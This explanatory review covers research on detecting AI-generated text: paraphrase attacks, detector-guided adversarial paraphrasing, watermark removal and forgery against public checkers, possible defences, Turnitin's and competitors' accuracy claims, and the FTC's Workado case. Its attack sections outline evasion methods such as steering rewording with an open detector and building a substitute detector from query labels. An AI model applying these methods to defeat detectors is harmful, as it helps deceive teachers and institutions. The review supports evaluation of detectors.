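Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a language model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and applied it once to each AI-written passage, without access to a detector. DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2 fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. The rate for a watermark reader fell less, from 100% to 57.2%. Some detectors performed poorly even before paraphrasing. The 2023 version of GPTZero, for example, caught only 13.9% of the original passages. Krishna and colleagues did not test a stronger attack, paraphrasing each passage until one version passes, because it requires access to the detector.

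They also proposed a defence based on content rather than style. The company running the language model stores everything the model writes, then searches the store for passages whose content matches a suspect text. With 15 million stored texts, this found 80% to 97% of the paraphrases. It raises privacy problems, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Sadasivan and colleagues weakened the defence by paraphrasing each passage several times in succession, which cut its accuracy from 100% to below 60%. The same treatment cut a watermark reader's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave high marks for grammar to nearly 90% of the paraphrases, and for preserving the content to 70% or 83%, depending on the paraphrasing model.

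Developers responded by training detectors on paraphrased text. For RADAR, a 2023 classifier, they trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other, so each had to adapt as the other improved.

More recent tests suggest that plain paraphrasing is much less effective than it was, even against detectors without such training. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser against nine open detectors. AUROC rose for five of them, meaning AI text became easier to tell from human text overall, yet all nine flagged fewer AI texts at the 1% threshold. With Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. Both can happen together because paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike, which raised many low scores but pulled some high ones below a strict threshold. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026),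 AI text lightly reworded by a small language model was also at least as easy to separate from human text as before, for every detector in the study. This is probably because a paraphrasing model leaves traces of its own.

Most evaluations reword only the AI text. Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human texts too, and Binoculars then flagged 14% of them as AI-written, while one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. A student who writes an essay and then runs it through a paraphrasing tool could therefore be accused of having AI write it.

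### Rewording guided by an open detector

Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, gave the evader full access to one detector and no access to the one that would judge the text. A language model rewords the AI text while the first detector's scores steer its choice of words towards versions that look human. Cheng and colleagues call this adversarial paraphrasing. (Feizi was again a co-author.)

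The experiments used 2,000 AI-written and 2,000 human-written texts from MAGE, a public collection with many sources, along with separately generated sets of watermarked text. The eight detectors were four trained classifiers, two watermark readers and two predictability tests. Each of the four classifiers was used in turn to guide the rewording.

Rewording guided by OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large classifier reduced the detection rate by an average of 87.88%. This figure averages relative falls, so a drop from 17% to almost nothing counts slightly more than a drop from 100% to 13%. On average, the eight detectors flagged about 47% of the unaltered AI texts and about 8% after guided rewording.

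| Detector | Unaltered | Plain paraphrase | Guided by a different detector | Guided by the same detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (classifier) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.6–1.3% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa-Base (classifier) | 18.2% | 11.9% | 0.0–0.4% | 0.0% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2–29.1% | 4.5% |
| RADAR (classifier) | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4–8.0% | 3.1% |
| KGW (watermark) | 100% | 29.5% | 11.3–13.1% | not tested |
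| Unigram (watermark) | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.1–34.4% | not tested |
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3–1.2% | not tested |
| GLTR (predictability) | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1–0.4% | not tested |

The ranges in the fourth column cover the different guides. The MAGE classifier is a detector trained on the MAGE collection by the collection's makers, which helps explain its good result on unaltered text.

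Plain paraphrasing raised detection on two of the detectors, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT. The abstract reports increases of 8.57% and 15.03%, but the detailed results don't support those figures. At the 1% threshold, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate barely changed. AUROC rose much more clearly, from 0.767 to 0.881 for RADAR and from 0.666 to 0.873 for Fast-DetectGPT, in line with Shill and Nandi's later results. Guiding the same language model with a detector had the opposite effect, lowering Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from about 32% with unguided paraphrasing to about 1%.

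### Why the rewording transfers

For a company deciding whether to close its detector, transfer is the most important result here. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the need to avoid false positives, which requires every good detector to learn what human writing looks like. Good detectors should therefore learn similar models of human writing. Text reworded to pass one of them has moved closer to human writing in general, so it passes the others too.

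This is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test it separately, and their results fit it only partly. If the reworded text had become like human writing, every detector would do no better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. With RoBERTa-Large as the guide, AUROC fell to 0.338 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.400 for GLTR, which means these detectors usually rated the reworded AI text as more human than human-written text. RADAR's AUROC was 0.768, the same as before rewording. The guided text seems to have exaggerated some signs of human writing while keeping other signs of AI, so in principle a detector could still learn to recognise it.

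The explanation also doesn't fit the watermark detectors, which check for the pattern left by a key and don't model human writing. Rewording defeats them by replacing the words that carry the pattern, and plain paraphrasing had already replaced many of those words. Guidance lowered detection further, perhaps because it moves the text further from its original wording.

Detectors might also share mistakes. In *GradEscape*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on the same data and combined their scores. Even combining three detectors only halved the share of AI texts that evaded detection on one dataset. The researchers suggest that different models trained on the same data have similar weaknesses. If that is the main cause of transfer, a company with unusual training data would be safer than Cheng and colleagues' explanation implies.

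An evader can practise on an open detector without ever querying the closed one. Neither a limit on queries nor a system that looks for suspiciously similar queries would stop this. If no suitable open detector exists, an evader with some access to the closed one can build a substitute. Meng and colleagues did this with the yes/no labels from 2,000 queries per dataset. Text reworded against their substitutes evaded two commercial detectors, Sapling and Scribbr, between 45% and 79% of the time, counting any score above 0.5 as a flag.

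Keeping a detector closed still gives partial protection, and results for the MAGE classifier show roughly how much. MAGE flagged 4.5% of the reworded texts when the evader had used MAGE itself to guide the rewording, and 14% to 29% when the evader had used a different detector. The difference is larger for a student who cheats repeatedly. If each essay has a 20% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is flagged is 67%. At 4.5% per essay, it is 21%. An evader without access also can't check an essay before handing it in, which may deter some students even if the essay is unlikely to be flagged.

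### How far the result reaches

Cheng and colleagues tested their attack, which they call universal, only on open research systems. OpenAI built the two RoBERTa classifiers to recognise text from GPT-2. Five of the eight detectors were too weak for any school to buy, flagging only 12% to 32% of the AI texts before rewording. A fall from 17% to zero is weak evidence of what would happen to a product that starts at 85% or more.

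The low starting rates may be partly due to the test texts. Shill and Nandi found that for eight of their nine detectors, which language model wrote the text mattered more than any alteration to it. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but did worse than guessing on text from MPT, an older model. A test on essays from current chatbots could therefore give quite different rates, both before and after rewording.

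The average relative fall of 87.88% includes the guide detector and RoBERTa-Base, a smaller classifier of the same kind. Without those two, the average is still about 84%, so the effect of the rewording also transferred to dissimilar detectors in this group.

A weaker form of guidance gave a much smaller benefit. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) tested a simplified version in which a detector only helped to choose among a few finished paraphrases. Average detection across four open detectors fell from 45% to 22%, compared with 28% for plain paraphrasing, and the MAGE classifier still flagged 67% of the texts. Choosing among finished paraphrases is closer to what a student could do by submitting whole drafts to a detector. Their own method, which trains a paraphrasing model against two detectors, cut the average to 2.4% and also worked on two detectors not used in training. However,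 the texts clearly lost meaning and quality.

The quality of the rewording matters because an essay that passes the detector still has to satisfy a teacher. Cheng and colleagues relied on automatic measures, chiefly ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It gave 87% of the guided paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5. In one set of 100, though, 15 scored 3 or lower, compared with 7 of 100 plain paraphrases. On the rating scale, a score of 3 or lower means that important details or meanings had changed. One guided paraphrase scored 5 even though it altered a quotation. The original text described a campaign that urged people to "download the dot", and the paraphrase changed this to "collect The Dot", still in quotation marks. A teacher who knew the source would notice. The ratings also did not cover whether an essay still sounds like the student who hands it in.

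### Defences

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which means adding reworded AI texts to the detector's training data. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on news articles, adding 200 such texts cut the evasion rate to 11%. But the rate rose to 71% when they retrained their evader by the same method, with only chance variation between the two runs, because the detector had learned to recognise patterns in the first evader's output. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports better results for detectors trained on one model's paraphrases, which kept an AUROC above 0.94 on paraphrases from a model not seen in training. However, the Binoculars results show that detection at a strict threshold can fall even when AUROC stays high. Adversarial training probably helps against popular tools whose output the developer can collect, such as commercial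 humanizers, but less against an evader who adapts to the new detector.

Another defence is to paraphrase every text before scoring it, which should remove an evader's choice of words, but neither of two experiments produced results a school could use. Meng and colleagues trained detectors to work on paraphrased text, which held evasion below 20% on the news articles and, with one exception, below 10% elsewhere. However, the false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 10% on a set of questions and answers, and from an already high 14.8% to 64.3% on the news articles. Shill and Nandi tested paraphrasing with Fast-DetectGPT, without retraining, and detection got worse. AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on reworded text.

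### Public watermark checks

A company that watermarks its model's output could let the public check texts for the watermark without publishing the key. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the risk of doing this in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. They assumed an attacker who can use the watermarked model, see its other candidate words at each step, and query a public checker that returns a score. They tested three watermarks on two open models, with 500 prompts.

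Attackers who chose words according to the checker's answers removed the watermark from 96% to 100% of texts from the larger model, Llama 2, and 77% to 99% of texts from the other. For one watermark on Llama 2, the median text ended up only 1.43 standard deviations above the count of green words expected by chance, below the 4 needed for a flag. An automatic measure of fluency hardly changed. The attack took about 2.4 queries per token, or about 480 for a 200-token passage, so a limit of 20 queries would stop it, although an evader could still try 20 complete paraphrases.

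Other attackers try to forge the watermark in text that the company's model didn't write. In experiments on Llama 2, they succeeded 85% to 98% of the time, using about three queries per token.

Pang and colleagues' defence adds enough random noise to the checker's score to hide the effect of changing a single token. A secret key and the text determine the noise, so resubmitting a passage gives the same score, and an attacker can't average the noise away. For one watermark on Llama 2, this cut successful forgeries from 98% to zero, while the checker's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2%. With the other watermarks and model, it held forgery to around 20% or less. The accuracy figures don't show how much of the one-point loss comes from false flags, which a school would need to know.

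The noise was much less effective against watermark removal. An attacker who can't read the scores accurately chooses words almost at random from the model's suggestions, but even that weakens a watermark. Pang and colleagues left a better defence to future work and recommended that companies also limit queries and verify users' identities.

Still, the defence addresses forgery, the danger that a public checker increases most. An evader can remove many watermarks by paraphrasing, without a checker, so closing the checker would offer limited protection against removal. Forgery is harder without a checker but still possible. Sadasivan and colleagues' method queried only the model, and Pang and colleagues found that changing a word or two can give genuine watermarked text a false meaning. In 94% of cases, the altered text still carried enough of the watermark to be flagged.

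The same noise would probably do little to protect a classifier such as Turnitin's. People trying to evade it want a lower score, as people removing a watermark do, and they can practise on another detector whose scores have no noise.

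## Accuracy tests run by the companies that sell detectors

Most of what universities know about Turnitin's error rates comes from Turnitin. Its main claim is that the detector has a false positive rate under 1%, which it checks by running each new version on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Few outsiders could run a test that large. It is good evidence of how often the detector flags human-written academic papers, but it does not measure how much AI writing the detector finds.

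### What 700,000 old papers can show

A tester who collects essays today can't be sure who wrote them. Students may not admit to using ChatGPT, and sorting the essays with a detector would be circular. Papers from before ChatGPT mostly avoid this problem, because very few students then had a tool that could write an essay. Some may still contain AI text, since earlier language models and automatic paraphrasing tools already existed, but this would make the false positive rate look higher than it is.

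With 700,000 papers, chance hardly affects the result. At a rate of 1%, the detector would flag 7,000 papers, and the measured rate would be accurate to within about 0.02 percentage points. A subject that made up only 1% of the collection would still include 7,000 papers, enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 1.3%. Turnitin could also check whether the detector meets Feizi's standard of 0.01%, which would allow 70 flags in the collection. But Turnitin reports only "under 1%", which could mean 0.9% or 0.05%. A university that checks 100,000 human-written essays a year would get 900 false flags at the first rate and 50 at the second.

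Turnitin's tests on old papers don't measure how often the detector wrongly flags the work of today's students, who have spent years reading chatbot prose and may have picked up some of its style. If so, the current false positive rate is higher than the one Turnitin measures. Assignments have also changed, partly because teachers have redesigned them in response to AI.

Old papers also don't cover the writing aids that many schools now permit. Turnitin tested human-written documents corrected with Grammarly, a grammar checker, and says that the detector did not flag the changes "in most cases", but it gives no rate. It expects the detector to flag text that Grammarly's generative features have drafted or paraphrased. In *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, Chechitelli defined a false positive as fully human-written text that the detector identifies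 as AI-generated. That definition excludes text flagged because a student used a permitted AI tool, although the school would probably consider it unfair to accuse the student.

Tests on the old papers don't measure how easily a detector can be evaded either. The papers contain almost no AI text, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect result.

Turnitin also adjusts its model in response to the results. If it reuses the same papers each time, they become a less independent check with each round. Raising the threshold until fewer than 1% of them are flagged would reduce their independence only slightly, because the collection is so large. Retraining the detector on the papers it had wrongly flagged would be worse, because the detector could learn to pass those papers without improving on others. Turnitin doesn't say which adjustment it makes.

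### "For documents with over 20% of AI writing"

Turnitin says that its detector's false positive rate is under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". The 20% refers to the detector's score, the percentage of sentences it labels as AI. It can't refer to the actual amount of AI writing, since a fully human-written essay contains none.

Turnitin explains the 1% claim by saying that it might flag one in every 100 fully human-written documents, so the 1% is a share of all human-written essays. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, where the detector flags 850 of the 1,000 that are AI-written, there could be up to 90 false flags. If the 1% were instead a share of the essays that score over 20%, there could be at most eight. A disciplinary panel that misread the claim this way would underestimate the risk of a false accusation by a factor of about ten.

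The claim also excludes scores from 1% to 19%. In a blog post by Chechitelli, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that false positives were more common in that range. It considered hiding those scores, but teachers objected to losing the information, so it marked them with an asterisk instead. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a list of dated updates, the company hid the scores in July 2024, and teachers now see only the asterisk.

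Hiding the least reliable scores probably prevents some false accusations, but a teacher who sees the asterisk still learns that the detector labelled some sentences as AI. An essay with two AI-written paragraphs out of twelve similar ones would also typically score below the cut-off. Testers with access to the reports can no longer see whether human-written essays tend to score 2% or 19%, so they can't tell how much a small change in the detector could raise the false positive rate.

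### Errors in sentences and in whole essays

Turnitin's 2023 post gives a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, which Chechitelli explained as the share of highlighted sentences that a person wrote. The term usually means the share of human-written sentences that a detector flags. If a batch of essays contains 1,000 human-written sentences, and the detector highlights 100 sentences, four of them human-written, then 4% of the highlights are wrong, but the detector has flagged only 0.4% of the human-written sentences.

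Of the wrongly highlighted sentences, 54% were right next to real AI writing, 26% were two sentences away and 10% were three sentences away. The remaining 10%, or about four in every 1,000 highlighted sentences, were not near any AI writing. These errors therefore mainly affected students who had mixed their own writing with a model's.

A 40-sentence essay needs eight flagged sentences to reach a score of 20%. If the detector wrongly flagged each human-written sentence 4% of the time, independently of the others, about one in 6,000 human-written essays of that length would reach that score.

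Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the detector judges each sentence in context and a person's style runs through the whole essay and into their next one. Even with an average false positive rate under 1%, the detector could therefore wrongly flag a small group of students again and again. In an extreme case, the rate would be 1% if the detector wrongly flagged half of the essays by 2% of students and none by anyone else. Turnitin could check for this pattern if its old papers include several by the same students.

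### What changed after launch

When Turnitin launched the detector in April 2023, it said that it flagged text only when it was "98 percent sure" that AI had written the text. According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, the company said this was based on data from its "controlled lab environment". The claim is about flagged text, which may be why Mueck took it to mean that one flag in 50 is wrong.

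However, a figure like this from a laboratory doesn't apply to a university. If half of the essays in the laboratory collection are AI-written, the detector in the earlier example is correct for about 99% of the essays it flags, instead of about 90%.

Seven weeks after the launch, when the detector had processed 38.5 million submissions, Turnitin reported that real use was "yielding different results from our lab." It had investigated papers that teachers and institutions questioned, then run 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT's release through the detector. Besides adding the asterisk, it raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it combined the scores of opening and closing sentences, which the detector had wrongly flagged more often than others.

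Turnitin deserves credit for publishing this, but the disclosure also shows that its laboratory tests missed problems that appeared within weeks of real use. Some later faults were in the software around the model. In August 2023, Turnitin fixed a bug that sometimes highlighted bibliography references as AI writing. An update that December accidentally let the detector score essays that were too short, and the company took nine days to fix the error.

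Turnitin also ran one test on human writing that outsiders can obtain. Some researchers had claimed that detectors are biased against second-language writers, so Turnitin tested its detector on texts by native and non-native writers of English from three named research collections, none of which it had used in training. It sampled up to 2,000 texts for each combination of language group and length. For texts of at least 300 words, both groups had false positive rates slightly above the 1% target, but neither the excess nor the difference between the groups was statistically significant. For shorter texts, the gap was larger, and the rates were significantly above 1%.

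Turnitin concluded that the detector "is not biased" between native and non-native writers, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. With 2,000 essays in each group and flag rates near 1%, a difference would have to be about 0.6 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the detector flagged 1% of native writers and 1.5% of non-native writers, this test would probably not detect the difference. Most of the essays by non-native writers were also short tasks at roughly secondary-school level, because Turnitin had no comparable public collection of university work.

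### How much AI writing gets through

Turnitin has published less about missed AI text. In 2023, Chechitelli estimated to Drozdowski that the detector finds 85%, which could mean 85% of AI-written essays or 85% of AI-written text. If it missed 15% of the sentences in every generated essay, each essay would score 85% and be flagged, but if it missed 15% of essays entirely, about one in seven would go undetected.

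Turnitin currently explains its accuracy with an example instead of an overall rate. It says that if the detector labels 50% of a document as AI, the document could contain as much as 65% AI writing. In that case, the detector would have found 50 of every 65 AI-written sentences, or 77%. The example covers text within one document, so it doesn't show how many AI-written essays score below 20% and go undetected.

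There are no published rates for disguised text either. In December 2023 Turnitin announced that it could detect paraphrased AI text, and in August 2025 it announced that it could detect humanized text. It says it trains and tests the detector on leading paraphrasing and humanizing tools, but it won't name them because, it says, a list would help students evade detection. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the names secret but a much weaker one for withholding the overall detection rate, which would tell students little about which tool to choose.

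In August 2026, Turnitin stopped marking AI-paraphrased text in a separate colour because the signs that distinguish it from other AI text had become harder to interpret. This suggests that Turnitin couldn't reliably report separate results for paraphrased text in real submissions, where it doesn't know how the student produced the text. It isn't evidence that the detector finds less AI text, since it might still recognise both kinds as AI.

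In August 2025, Turnitin announced that it could detect text from GPT-5, although it hadn't trained the detector on that model. *iThenticate Product Updates*, the release notes for its product for researchers and publishers, cites "early internal tests" with wholly AI-generated text but gives no detection rate or number of texts. The newest models that Turnitin now lists as detectable in English date from March 2026. The list doesn't show how well the detector works on text from each model, or whether it detects text from newer ones.

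### The new model in October 2026

In October 2026, Turnitin changed the architecture of its English detector to improve accuracy where a text switches between human and AI writing. All error rates measured before then, including those from independent tests, describe an earlier version. The 4% error rate for highlighted sentences is probably the most out of date, because nearly all of those errors occurred near such switches.

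Turnitin repeats its test on old papers before each release, so the false positive rate for whole essays may well still be under 1%, but outsiders have only the company's word for this. They might not know that they need to test again, because Turnitin's general release notes for October listed new detectors for Turkish, German and Dutch but not the change to the English detector.

Older measurements are still somewhat useful, because a new version has probably learned from much of the same data and may classify ordinary human prose similarly. But one update can change detection rates sharply, as it did for Pangram on GPT 5.4. Turnitin updated its English model in October 2025 and February 2026, so a study that takes a year to appear probably describes a version the company has already replaced.

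These updates also make scores hard to compare over time. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before the October 2025 update and a final version submitted after it might get different scores. Existing reports keep their old scores, but the current model scores any essay that is resubmitted. If a student appeals against a score from before an update, the university can't reproduce it by resubmitting the essay. A lower score from the new model might mean that the original flag was a mistake, or that the new model misses AI text that the old one found.

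Turnitin's figures on cheating have the same problem. In a February press release, Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 contained more than 80% AI writing, compared with about 3% when it launched the detector. The first figure comes from the latest version of the detector and the second from the original, so some of the increase may come from better detection, although students probably do use AI much more than in 2023. Turnitin could find out how much by running the latest version on a sample of essays from 2023.

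### GPTZero and Pangram

GPTZero publishes more figures than Turnitin but little about how it obtained them. In *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero*, Tian, Cui and Adam report internal tests on "hundreds to thousands" of texts that the company created and selected. They compare GPTZero with the commercial detectors Turnitin, Copyleaks and Originality.

| Test | Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | Share of AI text missed |
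|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI text, November 2023 | GPTZero | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Human or AI text, November 2023 | Turnitin | 95% | 2% | 8% |
| Including mixed text, August 2024 | GPTZero | 96.5% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Including mixed text, August 2024 | Copyleaks | 87.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Including mixed text, August 2024 | Originality | 82.5% | 8.2% | 14.4% |

The 2023 accuracy figures are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of human and AI texts. On such a set, about 2% of GPTZero's flags would be wrong. If only one essay in ten were AI-written, the same error rates would make about 15% of its flags wrong. Tian and colleagues also say they keep the false positive rate at 1% or less, but their own results show 2%. The test may have been too small to distinguish the two rates. With 500 human texts, for example, the difference would be five flags.

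The 2024 comparison favours GPTZero because GPTZero has a "mixed" label and, according to Tian and colleagues, its competitors have no equally good way of classifying mixed text. The competitors' errors include mixed texts they called wholly human or wholly AI, so the results depend partly on which labels each product offers. A school can't use the 8.2% to learn how often Copyleaks flags fully human essays.

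Tian and colleagues don't give the texts or the thresholds. They say that outside organisations, including a laboratory at Penn State, help with independent reviews of the benchmarking, but they don't include the findings. Anyone can test GPTZero on their own essays, but outsiders can't repeat the company's test without its texts. Even with the texts, they couldn't use the current product to check the 2023 figures, because GPTZero updates its model every month.

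The Decoder reported Pangram's figure of 98.83% for text from 13 humanizers, but this is hard to interpret without the test texts and the threshold. Pangram also uses generated "mirrors" in training. If it built its test texts in the same way as its training texts, the detector would probably do better on them than on real essays. Outsiders can pay to run a new test of Pangram or GPTZero, but most of them can't do this with Turnitin.

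### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

OpenAI published much worse results for its free AI-text classifier, which it released in January 2023 and withdrew later that year. This classifier was separate from the watermarking system that OpenAI never released. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones, according to OpenAI figures quoted in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. OpenAI also warned that the classifier was "very unreliable" on texts under 1,000 characters and sometimes very confident when it was wrong, the technology news site DIGIT reported.

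Among 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written, a detector with these error rates would correctly flag 260 and wrongly flag 810, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The comparison with Turnitin's "under 1%" isn't entirely fair, since a challenge set presumably contains difficult texts. But OpenAI published both error rates at launch, so a school could have worked out that the classifier was unsuitable for misconduct cases. OpenAI later withdrew it because of its "low rate of accuracy".

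### The case against Workado

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, for advertising its detector's accuracy without adequate evidence. The company claimed that its AI Content Detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other models. It offered limited free use and, for about a year, unlimited use for $49 a month. It also advertised that the product could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

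According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the detector nor tested it. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half human-written and half generated by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, although it promoted the product mainly for marketing and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

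In its press release, the FTC called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" and compared its performance to a coin toss. This confuses accuracy with the detection rate, which is the share of AI texts flagged. A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If the 74.5% accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector flagged only about 4% of the human ones. It therefore performed much better than a coin toss, though still far below what Workado advertised.

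Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, it may make claims about how well a detector works only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts. Workado must have enough evidence, of good enough quality and recent enough, each time it makes a claim. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

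Workado must also keep detailed records of any test it relies on:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the test data, including the sources and the proportion of texts in each category
- how it processed the test data, compared with the training data
- what it did to keep training texts out of the test
- why the test data suit the way customers will use the product
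- the statistical analysis, including tables of correct and incorrect classifications

The order also requires Workado to keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints. These requirements bind only Workado, but they are a useful standard for other companies. Turnitin publishes the size and approximate age of its collection of old papers, but not the papers' sources, the proportion from each subject or the number of false flags.

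The order doesn't require anyone outside Workado to run the tests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) had asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that ordinary customers can't check such claims themselves. The FTC replied that independent testing can be part of the evidence but that the order already gave enough protection. It also rejected a request from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that Workado publish its detector's performance online.

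In its earlier description of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC wrote that Workado would have to post a statement describing its evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to such a provision in its definitions but doesn't contain it, so Workado doesn't have to show its test records to the people who rely on its detector. It must still keep those records and give them to the FTC on request.

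## Independent tests of commercial detectors

Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg Businessweek test its detector in 2024. Davalos and Yin (2024), in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, tested GPTZero and Copyleaks instead. Through a public records request, they obtained 500 essays that applicants had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The detectors flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, sometimes with a stated certainty of nearly 100%.

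Later testers have also concentrated on the detectors that are easiest to access. Pangram and GPTZero offer paid automated access, so a researcher can score thousands of texts. Turnitin sells only to institutions, so its testers have generally needed a university licence. Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, describes a recent test in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, presumably on such a licence. People had written some of the essays, chatbots had written others, and the rest were mixed. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays but had trouble with the mixed ones.

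This is encouraging for Turnitin, but the test is too small to confirm a false positive rate under 1%. Even if all 81 essays had been human-written and none had been flagged, a rate as high as 3.6% would still be plausible.

Another test had a less flattering result. According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), researchers ran 192 texts through two detectors, and Turnitin classified 61% correctly and Originality 69%. Both did badly on texts that combined human and AI writing. MercoPress gives no false positive rate, so the 61% doesn't show how many of Turnitin's errors would have been false accusations. (The article also links to a rival detector, which is a reason for some caution.)

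Even detectors that anyone can buy can be awkward to test. Epoch AI found that its Originality subscription didn't include automated queries, so it uploaded passages in bulk through the website and rescored by hand the two that failed. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) thank Pangram for the use of its API and say that the cost of detection and humanizing limited the size of their study.

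### The first tests

In 2023, Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues compared 14 detectors, including Turnitin, on 54 texts. None reached 80% accuracy. Each of the six groups of texts, such as untouched AI text and paraphrased AI text, contained nine texts, so one text could change a detector's result for a group by 11 percentage points.

Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native writers had written for an English test. Davalos and Yin report that the detectors flagged more than half of these essays, yet were "near-perfect" on essays by American eighth-graders. The sample was small, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. James Zou, the study's senior author, told Davalos and Yin that detectors are more likely to flag generic and formulaic word choices. People writing in a second language often have a smaller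 vocabulary, which makes their next word easier to predict.

Liang and colleagues didn't test Turnitin's detector. Turnitin replied that its own test had found a larger gap between native and non-native writers in texts under 300 words than in longer ones. Its detector no longer scores texts that short, but that doesn't help students whose schools use a different detector.

Mike Perkins and colleagues found in a 2024 study of 805 samples that simple changes meant to disguise AI text reduced detection from an already low 39.5% to about 22%.

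These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the companies have replaced all the products they tested, most of them many times. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas described earlier independent work as out of date and focused on tools that used antiquated techniques. The rates have probably changed a great deal, but the concern about second-language writers doesn't depend on their exact values, and recent testers have done little to settle it.

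### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human-written passages, all from before 2020, from six public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. Jabarian and Imas submitted all the texts to Pangram, GPTZero and Originality through automated queries, and ran the open-source RoBERTa classifier for comparison. They did not test Turnitin, and the collection contains no student essays.

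With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero falsely flagged 0.7% and missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality falsely flagged only 0.1%, but it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. RoBERTa flagged 95% of the human passages, so it was useless at this threshold.

At this threshold, GPTZero missed fewer passages than Pangram for three of the four models, but it made about 14 false flags. Which detector is better depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a miss. The thresholds also aren't comparable, since a score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors.

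Jabarian and Imas address both problems with a "policy cap", a limit on false positives that the user sets before comparing detectors. Each detector then gets whatever threshold keeps it within the cap.

| Cap on the false positive rate | Pangram misses | Originality misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7–51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 1–23% | 100% | over 99% |
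| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four language models. Pangram did well under every cap, and Jabarian and Imas conclude that it was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing much ability to detect AI text. It was also the cheapest, at 2.3 cents per correctly flagged passage, compared with 4.2 for Originality and 5.7 for GPTZero.

GPTZero's jump from missing everything to missing almost nothing can be explained by how it spaces its scores. Its false positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it had apparently given about 14 human passages a score at or near the maximum, where many AI passages also were. A cap of 0.5% requires fewer than ten false flags here, and GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. With about 14 false flags, a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2% is plausible, so GPTZero might meet the cap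 on another set of texts. The 100% miss rate depends on this collection as well as the score spacing, and doesn't show that the detector can't recognise AI writing.

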